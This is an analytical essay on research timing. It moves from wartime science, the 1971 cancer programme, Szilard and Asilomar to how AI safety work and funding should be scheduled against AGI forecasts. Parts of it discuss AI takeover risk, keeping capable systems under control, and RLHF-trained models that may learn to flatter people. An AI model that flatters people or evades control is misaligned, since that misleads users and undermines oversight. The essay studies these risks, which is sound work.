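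Wartime researchers used a great deal of old science. Implosion, penicillin and mRNA vaccines would all have been impossible without it. This shows the total value of the backlog, but not how much one more year of basic research would have added. Some of the backlog was also quite new. In 1939, only six years before the first bomb, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the evidence that uranium atoms can split.

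Practical work can also lead to basic science, so the backlog argument doesn't show that science should come first and applications afterwards. Gross and Sampat found that the wartime medical programme, which had practical aims, led to more basic research as well as more clinical research. For example, people who wanted better blood substitutes developed ways to separate blood into its parts, and other scientists used these methods after the war to study what the parts do. Mills and Mills quote a harsher critic, Daniel Sarewitz, who called Bush's view of curiosity-driven science a "bald-faced but beautiful lie" and wants science to aim at practical goals.

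Bush was also asking for a new agency to fund basic research, so he had a reason to emphasise how important that research was. A modest version of his claim, that a late push needs earlier research to build on, is still reasonable. But a funder can't use it to decide which earlier research to support, or whether to support it thirty years ahead or five.

### The cancer programme of 1971

A late push can also fail because the earlier knowledge isn't there. In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra \$100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976.

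There were reasons for optimism about curing cancer. Doctors had begun to cure some children with leukaemia by combining several drugs, and researchers were testing many thousands of chemicals against tumours, using methods modelled partly on the wartime search for malaria drugs. But the biologist Sol Spiegelman objected that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

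Spiegelman was largely right about the timing. In 1971 nobody had identified a mutated gene that drives a human cancer, and researchers first did so in 1982. Imatinib, one of the first drugs designed to block the product of such a gene, reached American patients in 2001. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, but much of this decline is because fewer people smoke and doctors find some cancers sooner.

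The institute paid for a large search for viruses that cause human cancer. The search found few, but research on animal tumour viruses led scientists to the genes involved in cancer, and methods from this field later helped them identify HIV. The programme failed as a last push towards a cure. It may still have been good value as early research on the biology of cancer, though we can't easily tell how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

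The cancer campaigners of 1971 believed they were near the end of the work, just as the vaccine researchers did in 2020. A funder can't simply decide to support research at the last stage, because it may be impossible to tell which stage a problem has reached. One useful sign is whether anybody has made the thing work on a small scale. Doctors had seen penicillin help patients before the government tried to mass-produce it. By 1971 they had seen drugs cure a few kinds of cancer, but this didn't show that similar drugs would cure the common ones. Research can also succeed without this sign. Nobody had set off a small atomic bomb before 1945, but physicists had a theory that let them calculate what would happen.

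### What the successes share and what they hide

In all three successes, people knew roughly what they were trying to build and could quickly tell whether an attempt had worked. Los Alamos carried out hundreds of implosion experiments in under a year. Penicillin could help a dying patient within days, and the main vaccine trial took less than four months because so many people were catching the virus. A cancer researcher may have to wait five years to learn whether patients survive, in which case a five-year programme would allow one attempt, compared with sixty if results came monthly.

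In each case, researchers could also build on earlier knowledge, and a government was willing to pay. The Manhattan Project cost about \$2 billion at the time. The medical programme cost about \$21 million, but even that was ten times as large as any earlier federal spending on medical research. The cancer programme shows that money alone was not enough, but we can't tell from these cases which of the other conditions mattered most.

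These cases also don't show how often a late push works. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War II crisis innovation model* (2023), Gross and Sampat note how often people use the Manhattan Project as a model, and argue that the wider wartime research effort is a better guide to some problems. People remember the bomb because it worked. If Segrè's measurements had come a year later, or if implosion had failed, the plutonium programme might be a standard example of why not to build factories before doing the research.

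Even the successes were closer to failure than they look. Two days before the first test of the plutonium bomb, scientists set off a copy without the plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real one would fail. Good blocks of explosive had been so scarce that George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, had spent most of a night repairing faulty ones with a dental drill.

To estimate the odds that late research succeeds, we would need a list of late research efforts that includes the forgotten ones. Among these cases, the medical committee's contracts come closest, because they include projects that failed. Gross and Sampat's verdict of a "mixed" wartime record is therefore better evidence about late research in general than the story of penicillin. The contracts are still a favourable sample, since the committee funded only projects that expert reviewers had recommended,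 in a country with plenty of unused science to draw on and an army waiting for the results.

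## How often has research done many years ahead solved the problem it foresaw?

A fair list of early research efforts should also include the forgotten ones. The closest thing to such a list is *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Rick Korzekwa collected 20 leads on people who had tried to deal with a problem a decade or more in advance, and spent about half an hour on each. He found no clear example of prescient action, though he thought six of the leads might qualify on closer study.

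AI Impacts wanted to know whether any past effort had worked despite having features that might make preparations for advanced AI likely to fail. It looked for efforts to address a severe and novel problem decades ahead, based on a complicated prediction. Other scientists had to be mostly unconcerned about the problem, the solution had to be useful for little else, and the people working on it had to get little feedback on whether they were succeeding.

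### What the scores measure

Korzekwa rated each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. The number of years in advance has a weight of 20 out of 44, lack of feedback has 10, complexity of the prediction has 5, and the other four criteria share 9. For comparison, he also rated two cases that Katja Grace had studied in depth: the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to control nuclear weapons, and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

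| Case | Score | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard (comparison case) | 7.24 | |
| Warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | Feedback seems to have been available |
| Open Quantum Safe (encryption software) | 6.80 | Little information on how it began |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 | The prediction was wrong |
| Year 2000 computer bug | 5.76 | Easy to fix shortly beforehand |
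| Asilomar conference (comparison case) | 5.70 | The feared dangers were immediate |
| Preparations for Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 | Earlier hurricanes had taught lessons |
| Campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 | The harm had already begun |

A high score means that a case resembles the kind of effort AI Impacts had in mind, whether or not the effort worked. This is how *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book about overpopulation, scored higher than Asilomar.

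The ranking also depends heavily on dates. The scoring formula gives an action 7.1 for timing if it was taken ten years ahead and 2.75 if it was taken when the threat arrived. After weighting, that difference changes the final score by about two points, more than the gap between Szilard and Asilomar.

Korzekwa gave each score a range as well as a best guess. On average, the top of the range was 80% higher than the bottom, and in more than half of the cases the top was above Szilard's 7.24. So the survey can rule out some poor examples, such as the campaign against leaded petrol, but it can't show that there are no good ones.

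The cases fell furthest short on timing and feedback. Ratings for lack of feedback averaged 3.8, and no case scored above 7. The Swiss, for example, prepared mountain defences against an invasion that never came, but they could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be easier to get than people expect, in which case people preparing for AI should find some too, or that AI may be one of the rare problems that people have to solve at the first attempt. The ratings fit both explanations, but they would also be this low if efforts without feedback tend to fizzle out and leave no trace.

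### Szilard's patent

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany for England in 1933, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction that autumn. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can set off two more atoms, and the number keeps doubling. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would involve as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium. He applied for a British patent in June 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. He asked the authorities to keep the patent secret, warning that the process might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

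On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds "a germ of rightness" among many mistakes in Szilard's patent, which people often remember as a plan for the bomb. Szilard was right that neutrons could sustain a chain reaction, but he didn't know that atoms could split in two (*fission*), which nobody discovered until late 1938. In Szilard's main example, particles pass back and forth between carbon and beryllium. Each step releases only one particle, so the reaction would never grow, and half of the steps need a pair of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. One commenter on the blog thinks Wellerstein is too harsh, since the physicist Ernest Rutherford had suggested such particles in 1920. Wellerstein replied that Szilard was still trying to patent a process that depended on hypothetical particles.

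Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted the patent to attract British money for research, as he told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It leaves open whether he wanted secrecy or military attention, but concludes that the patent achieved neither. More money might not have helped much, because Szilard planned to fire neutrons at many elements to see whether any would start a chain reaction, and he wanted to begin with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table.

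Szilard's early work also helped him indirectly, which is the kind of benefit Ord allows for early specialist research. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he had been thinking about the problem for five years. He realised almost immediately that fission might be the reaction he had been looking for, and he could quickly tell which of his old ideas were still useful. But this didn't put him five years ahead of other physicists. Enrico Fermi and others also saw the possibility of a chain reaction soon after the news, and Szilard was ahead of them mainly in taking the danger seriously.

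### The secrecy campaign

In 1935 Szilard also suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists disliked scientific secrecy and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he was considering. Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

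Szilard tried again once he knew about fission. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on it, to say that a cable about secrecy might follow. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea and published their finding that fission releases neutrons. By early April, Szilard and his friends had won over the main American groups, and leading British physicists had promised support. Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and had been misled by a press report into thinking much of the news was already out. His team then published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, and within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

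The campaign for secrecy had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret. Fermi thought this was absurd, but the head of their group at Columbia University eventually asked him not to publish. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. The secrecy also led French and British scientists to wrongly dismiss carbon. By the summer, the physicist Gregory Breit had set up a committee that screened American papers on fission before publication.

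Hiding a measurement does little except slow down other people's research, so this work was highly specific. MIRI says it probably did slow the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The successful part also came only five years before the bomb, when physicists already knew about fission. By 1940 Szilard could point to a particular number in a particular paper that needed hiding, which he couldn't do in 1935.

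Szilard's best-known action, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that he prepared with Albert Einstein, probably mattered less than is commonly thought. It led to a committee that paid for small experiments. Wellerstein told Grace that the American bomb programme really accelerated after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and he doubts that the letter changed the timetable. If the letter did speed up the programme, that wasn't clearly a good thing. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the American effort rested on a mistaken belief in a race with Germany. An early warning can speed up the technology it warns about, so counting the warning as a success requires a view on whether faster development was desirable.

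### Asilomar

The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms, is a popular example of scientists dealing with a danger in advance. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The group planned to put the result into living bacteria, but Berg decided against it after another scientist raised concerns.

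A year later, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. A committee led by Berg called for a pause on some experiments in July 1974, and everybody complied. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, ended the pause and drew up safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

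*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that the scientists were hardly looking ahead at all. The technique already existed, and researchers had experiments ready to run. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that people at the conference spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Asilomar is therefore an example of late work, done after the technique had taken shape but before its use had spread. It could still influence events because laboratories can change their procedures much faster than a car industry can change its engines.

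The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1975. The pause and most of the rules applied only to recombinant DNA, so they prevented little harm. The general safety procedures were more useful, because molecular biology was attracting people from other fields who had never learned to handle microbes, and the procedures forced them to learn. The conference also plausibly helped scientists avoid government regulation, which is a benefit only if regulation would have been worse.

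If the danger had been real, the rules would probably have helped to some extent, but how much would have depended on the harm a single escape could do. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that the precautions halve the risk. The precautions would then prevent half of the harm if each escape caused an upset stomach, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. One measure also relied on a strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to be unable to survive outside the laboratory, but the strain turned out to be hardier than scientists believed.

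### Why are clear cases so rare?

The obvious explanation is that early attempts usually fail. MIRI considered this possibility in 2013, when it asked Jonah Sinick to study past attempts to plan decades ahead (*How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, 2013). A companion post, *Can we know what to do about AI?*, raises the worry that highly targeted actions today can rarely improve distant events. Szilard's patent fits this explanation. So does a better prediction from the 1940s, when Szilard, Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush foresaw a nuclear arms race. Bush pressed for international control of the bomb before any other country had one, but his effort failed when relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

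The survey, however, is poor evidence of a high failure rate. Even if all 20 leads had been real attempts and all had failed, a true success rate of 14% would produce 20 failures in a row about one time in twenty. If only the six promising leads count, a success rate of 39% would produce six failures in a row about as often. Korzekwa was also unsure, for most of those six, what people had done or what effect it had, and he didn't find that the six had failed.

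Older forecasts don't settle the question either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead had been, but found it difficult to learn much of value from them.

Early attempts may be worth making even if most fail. A project with a 2% chance of success is worth funding if success is worth more than fifty times the cost. But funders should spread their money over many small projects and prefer those that produce something useful even when the forecast is wrong, as the Asilomar safety training did.

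It is also possible that hardly anyone tries to solve problems many years ahead. AI Impacts asked friends and colleagues for examples and offered a bounty for good leads, but most of the cases on its list, such as hurricanes and treaties, didn't fit. *On Asilomars*, a Stanford Law School post that describes itself as lightly researched, counts at least two occasions, plus a few arguable ones, on which scientists called for a pause in their research until a meeting could sort out the issues. People have good reasons not to try. Szilard looked like a crank in 1935, and Cotton-Barratt thinks that kind of embarrassment discourages people from preparing for unlikely scenarios.

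In that case the lack of successes is no reason for pessimism, and one more attempt could be valuable because so few people are making one. Before starting, though, it would be sensible to ask those who declined to work on the problem why they did. British physicists had a good reason in 1935, because no known reaction behaved as Szilard needed. That was a reason not to spend much on his idea, but it also meant he knew exactly which discovery to watch for.

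### Hidden successes and narrow criteria

Some successes may have gone unnoticed. When people fix a problem before it does any harm, the fix can look unnecessary afterwards, and little gets written about it, so half an hour of searching is unlikely to find much. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin could make microbes resistant, but AI Impacts couldn't tell whether the warning had changed anything. It also couldn't rate a 2006 conference on post-quantum cryptography after 45 minutes of looking, even though that field produced official encryption standards 18 years later.

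People forget failures as well as successes, so forgotten successes don't prove that early work succeeds more often than it seems to. Suppose 20 of 100 early efforts succeeded, and a search finds one in ten of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures. It will find two successes and four failures, making early work look more successful than it was. If failures are easier to find because people enjoy mocking bad predictions, early work will look less successful than it was. Following a list of old warnings forwards would give a fairer count, as with the medical findings from 1979 to 1983. Researchers starting early work now could make such a count easier by writing down what they expect to happen and what would count as having helped.

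The criteria probably explain much of the scarcity. If half of all early efforts had each of the seven features, and the features were independent, only one effort in 128 would have all seven. A list of 20 would then probably contain none, whether or not early work tends to succeed. The true odds are better than that, because the features aren't independent and Korzekwa was choosing leads that seemed to have them. Several of the criteria also tend to exclude good work. An effort that makes progress will usually attract other scientists, and then it no longer counts as one they ignored. Researchers who find a way to test their ideas lose points for having feedback. The 2017 work on coronavirus spikes would lose points for having feedback and for being useful against more than one virus.

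This explanation has the most practical consequences, because a researcher choosing early work doesn't have to choose the kind that AI Impacts was looking for. If a project would be useful for only one version of the problem, and nobody will know whether it worked until the technology arrives, the survey contains no clear example of such a project succeeding. The researcher can often avoid this by practising on a smaller problem of the same kind or by picking a method that would be useful under several designs. If neither is possible, a short attempt like Szilard's is easier to defend than a whole career, especially if it ends by stating clearly what would have to be discovered before the work could continue.

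## How has the argument been applied to AI safety research, and how has it fared?

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and many worry most about systems that don't exist yet. Like Szilard in 1934, they have to decide how much research to do before anyone knows how the dangerous systems will work. They have publicly debated the timing of their work since 2014, so we can compare their advice with what happened next.

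### What the forecasts said in 2014 and 2026

Ord's advice to delay specialist research depended on a forecast of when AI would arrive. Writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, he used a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years ahead, which left time for a decade of recruiting, training and course setting before the main research effort.

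One commenter asked whether 25 to 35 years was really a long time, since AI might arrive in 10, before most of the safety research had been done. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt modelled the same worry and warned against neglecting early arrival.

Ord collected more recent forecasts in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. The forecasters define the threshold differently, so the years are only roughly comparable.

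| Forecast | What would arrive | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey used in 2014 | Roughly human-level AI | 2040 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, interviewer | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
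| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 |

Ord's median estimate is two years earlier than the one he used in 2014, so for him AI is closer mainly because twelve years have passed. Other forecasts have moved much more. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the time left fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, so anyone who had planned their research around the first estimate would have had to discard the plan.

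Suppose a field followed Ord's advice and spent 2014 to 2024 growing and planning. If AI arrives in 2040, the field has sixteen years left for research on the problem itself, enough for eight of the two-year discoveries in the earlier example of serial depth. If AI arrives in 2030, the field has six years left, enough for three.

Cotton-Barratt's warning has held up better. His colleagues' median estimate implied about an 18% chance that human-level AI would come by 2035, assuming it came within seventy years. Ord's 2026 forecast puts the chance between 20% and 50%, and Kokotajlo's puts it above 60%. One of Cotton-Barratt's two models favoured preparing for late arrival, but even that model would favour preparing for early arrival if the chance of early arrival rose above 25% and the other estimates stayed the same.

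The new forecasts may be wrong as well. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. Ord uses a more demanding standard, and his 80% interval for truly transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. But hedging against early arrival only requires it to be plausible, and informed people now find it much more plausible than they did in 2015.

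The recruiting half of Ord's advice has also done fairly well. He recalls that about ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which studies how institutions should manage AI. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. But growth has been slower than the most hopeful estimates. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At those rates, one hour of recruiting in 2014 would have produced 3 to 15 hours by 2026. Ord thought early movement building could well produce a hundred hours, although he didn't say by when.

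### Two early research programmes

MIRI, which commissioned Grace's study of Szilard, ran the best-known theoretical programme of the 2010s. Its 2014 agenda included questions such as how a machine should reason about a world it is part of, and how it should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI chose questions that would remain open even with unlimited computing power, so the answers wouldn't depend on which kind of AI people eventually built. That seems a sensible way to choose early work.

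In 2016 MIRI published an impressive answer to the question about unproved statements, a procedure called logical induction. It is far too slow for practical use and has no known role in today's chat models. The following year MIRI began a second, mostly private line of research. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, explaining that it had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding unless new policies gave the field more time.

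So general research can fail for a reason that has little to do with nearsightedness. A theory that applies to every design is no use if nobody finishes it before the first dangerous design arrives. The results so far are also consistent with the possibility that MIRI was right about what the problem requires but started too late, because it needed another thirty years.

A more concrete research programme might have done worse. A group that tried in 2010 to make the leading AI designs safe would probably have worked on systems that large neural networks overtook within a few years.

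MIRI's influence on other people may matter more than its theorems. DeepMind's founders met an important early investor through a conference MIRI organised. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, and thought this had done much to speed it up, which was the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. Ord counts growth as a benefit of early work, but here some of it seems to have gone to the people building the technology.

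The other programme stayed closer to working systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI towards goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as doing a good backflip. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A separate program learns to predict these choices, and the robot practises whatever this program scores highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

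Researchers later applied the method to text. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small language model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, which came out that November, used the same method.

The 2017 team could not have known that chat models would become the leading form of AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in the same month. The team's method still carried over to the new design because it needs only behaviour that people can compare. The team could also see within days whether an experiment had worked, whereas nobody could test MIRI's theories on a real system.

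Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been a partial success as safety research. It has made present systems better behaved, but we don't yet know whether it would keep a far more capable system under control. People can't reliably choose between two answers they don't understand, and a model trained on their approval may learn to flatter them.

Another objection is that the work sped up AI, because a chat model that follows instructions is a much better product. One commenter in a forum discussion of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) thought that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race between companies. Christiano has defended the research as a necessary step towards better safety methods. He also argues that companies could have made chat models nearly as useful by other means, such as training them on examples of good answers. If he is right, the 2017 work did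 little to speed up either AI or the arrival of better-behaved chat models, and most of its value would be in what safety researchers learned from it.

More generally, a safety method that makes money is likely to be adopted, and the likelihood of adoption is one of the four factors in the value of research. But profitability also makes it more likely that somebody else would have developed the method anyway, and that the method hastens the danger.

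### Is time near arrival worth more?

Someone in the same discussion quoted "Paul", almost certainly Christiano, on the value of time at different stages. He thought most of the safety community's work was no more than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, though the average gap might be smaller. As the danger becomes more immediate, people put more effort into safety, and safety research becomes much more useful. Many people in the field call this last period "crunch time".

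The factor of ten matches Ord's guess from 2014, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates are personal judgements by people who had been reading the same arguments for years.

Christiano used a more cautious ratio to work out when it would be worth losing time now to gain time later. Suppose the world loses one year now and gets back half a year near the end. If later years are twice as good, it breaks even, since

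0.5 × 2 = 1

Making up for the lost year would take five weeks if later years were ten times as good, and ten months if they were only 1.2 times as good.

Time lost to faster progress now could be regained later, because developers who push ahead early would use up the easy improvements and have fewer left for a sudden rush at the end. Christiano imagined that OpenAI had built GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in 2010 instead. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further progress would have been slower because developers would already have been doing bigger training runs. He thought the world would probably have been better off. If one later year is worth two earlier ones, losing those five years would be worthwhile as long as the slower finish gave back at least two and a half. But he also thought that faster progress had changed from helpful to harmful at about the time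 of GPT-3, so his argument was not a reason to speed up in 2023.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says many at the company think the safest course is for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason is that arriving early leaves less *compute overhang*, roughly a reserve of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. Several commenters suspected that OpenAI was justifying what it wanted to do anyway. One pointed out that Altman had since tried to raise money to make more AI chips, which would add to the overhang. Another replied that OpenAI had postponed GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the field.

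The suspicion seems reasonable even if the theory is sound. The year lost at the start is fairly certain, while the half-year gained at the end depends on how AI would have developed otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) agrees that crunch time is, roughly, more valuable than the time before it, but says it is unclear how much more, even for a single goal. Researchers will have stronger models and a clearer idea of what the critical systems look like. Companies will also be able to pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a particular model safe, which they can't do until the model exists. But many more people will be trying to influence AI by then, and events may move much faster. Many of the advantages also depend on people realising that critical systems are close.

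Crowding matters here because an extra calendar year adds a year of work from every researcher in the field. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers now and will be 1,000 shortly before AI arrives, all equally productive. An extra year then would allow ten times as much research as an extra year now, but each researcher would get no more done in it. So it can make sense to delay AI at that stage even if it makes no sense for today's researchers to wait. Christiano argued both that extra time is more valuable late and that work is too, but the first claim doesn't establish the second.

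Stein-Perlman thinks that slowing AI now mostly doesn't use up the chance to slow it later, since a policy that works once makes similar policies more likely. The main exception is a leading company's head start, which it can use only once. A temporary ban on the largest training runs would let the followers catch up, whereas a higher price for computing power would slow everyone by about the same amount. If the leaders would use their head start to be careful in the last stage, it is therefore better to slow AI in ways that preserve it.

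### Pausing at the last stage

If safety research time is most valuable near AGI's arrival, a pause should also come late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) recommends a late pause for many of the cases he models. Under this strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

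(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting may be better, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the model, people have 40 years of life left on average, so about 2.5% die each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile roughly when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points times the chance that a launch would go well.

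Suppose the risk starts at 40%. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay on these assumptions is a little over six years, by which time the risk is about 10%. If research removes nine-tenths of it each year, the best delay is a year and a half. If it removes only a fiftieth, launching at once gives the longest life expectancy, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom also finds that the best delay is longest when safety progress is slow but not too slow. Most of the best delays he finds are under ten years.

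The result depends mainly on how fast research lowers the risk during the pause. If researchers can remove a fifth of the risk each year once they can study the actual system, but only a fiftieth before that, the pause should come after the system is built. Pausing then would require somebody to hold back a finished and very valuable product, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

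Bostrom's calculation also leaves out everybody who hasn't been born. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom concedes that he wouldn't argue for this as the correct moral view, only as one part of a more complicated one. The commenter cites Bostrom's earlier finding that, once future generations count, even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely. Most people in this debate, including Ord, care a great deal about future generations, so they have little reason to accept Bostrom's answer about how long to pause, though they can still use his point about when to do it.

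Some company leaders now want to slow down too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. Early in 2025 he had predicted that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. On that forecast, a year or two gained through coordination would come shortly before such AI arrives, when Christiano thinks time is most valuable.

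### How fast should a funder spend?

A funder can save money and hire people later, even though a researcher can't store up working hours. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for finding the best rate of spending.

The model has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety, about \$4 billion. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save money, which then grows. Research may lose value as AI designs change, which is a form of nearsightedness, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The program searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success,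 averaged over the possible arrival dates.

The table gives the average share of the fund that Cook and Corlouer's schedules spend each year from 2022 to 2030. It gives ranges for the hard problems where the figures they quote differ slightly.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
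| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending at most 3% a year, which is below the best rate in every case in the table. With medium difficulty and a median of 2040, the best schedule did about 15% better than a constant 4% a year, enough to raise a 20% chance of success to about 23%.

The bottom row follows from the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard and AI is far off, a small fund can't yet reach the steep part of the curve, so it does better to save and grow. When the problem is hard and AI is close, there is no time to save, so the funder spends heavily, though this may not be enough. In most cases the model does not support ignoring a likely early arrival to prepare for a late one.

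The medians in the table were 8, 18 and 28 years away in 2022. Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away, which puts it between the first two columns. Kokotajlo's is 4 years away, closer than any in the table.

Some of the results are hard to interpret. The best spending rate goes up if research becomes cheaper as it accumulates, which makes sense, but it also goes up if research becomes more expensive. Cook and Corlouer call the second case "highly serial" and say they were surprised by the result and planned to look into it. The model makes each further step cost more money but doesn't require a minimum number of years, so it doesn't quite represent serial depth, such as a funder's belief that safety needs ten discoveries in sequence.

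They also added a "fire alarm", a short period when everybody knows that AGI is about to arrive and the funder can spend its remaining money. Spending a tenth of the money over the six months after the alarm improved the outcome by 36%. Oddly, it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. But a reviewer noticed that the value of spending after the alarm wrongly depended on the units used for money, so the 36% deserves little weight. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm.

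The assumption of a single funder is more worrying, because real funders react to each other and may spend less when others spend more. Cook and Corlouer also admit that they model other people's research poorly, especially over long periods. This is a serious gap for a question about timing, as the just-in-time argument showed.

The assumption about savings soon came into doubt. Cook and Corlouer had named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders playing a crucial role. Less than three weeks after they published, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. A movement can lose money it saves for later, which is a reason to spend faster. But money already spent wasn't entirely safe either, because the exchange's creditors also tried to recover grants that the foundation had paid.

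### Which arrival date should researchers prepare for?

Some people argue that work aimed at AI arriving very early has the most *leverage*, meaning that it would achieve the most if AI did arrive then. Few people are preparing for an early arrival, and it probably carries a higher risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Forethought tested this argument in January 2026 by comparing scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

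The new element is the value of the future that a success would save. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world goes well afterwards, and less if a few people would seize power anyway. Two Forethought researchers estimated the chance of avoiding each of several such failures, then multiplied these chances to get a rough value for the future in each scenario.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
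| First researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The two give absolute values that differ by a factor of three to five, but they agree that success is worth most in 2035. They think very early arrival makes it easier for a small group to take control, while late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence. A success in 2035 is worth 29% more than one in 2027 on one estimate and 54% more on the other. Work that lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore as valuable as work that lowers it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

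Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2027, and more time would let them build organisations and train people. If the community grows by 10–25% a year, it would become two to six times as large in the eight years between the first two scenarios. Forethought therefore suggests that people working directly on preventing takeover should prepare for arrival in closer to two years, and funders for arrival in closer to ten. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it tentatively favours preparing for arrival in ten years or more.

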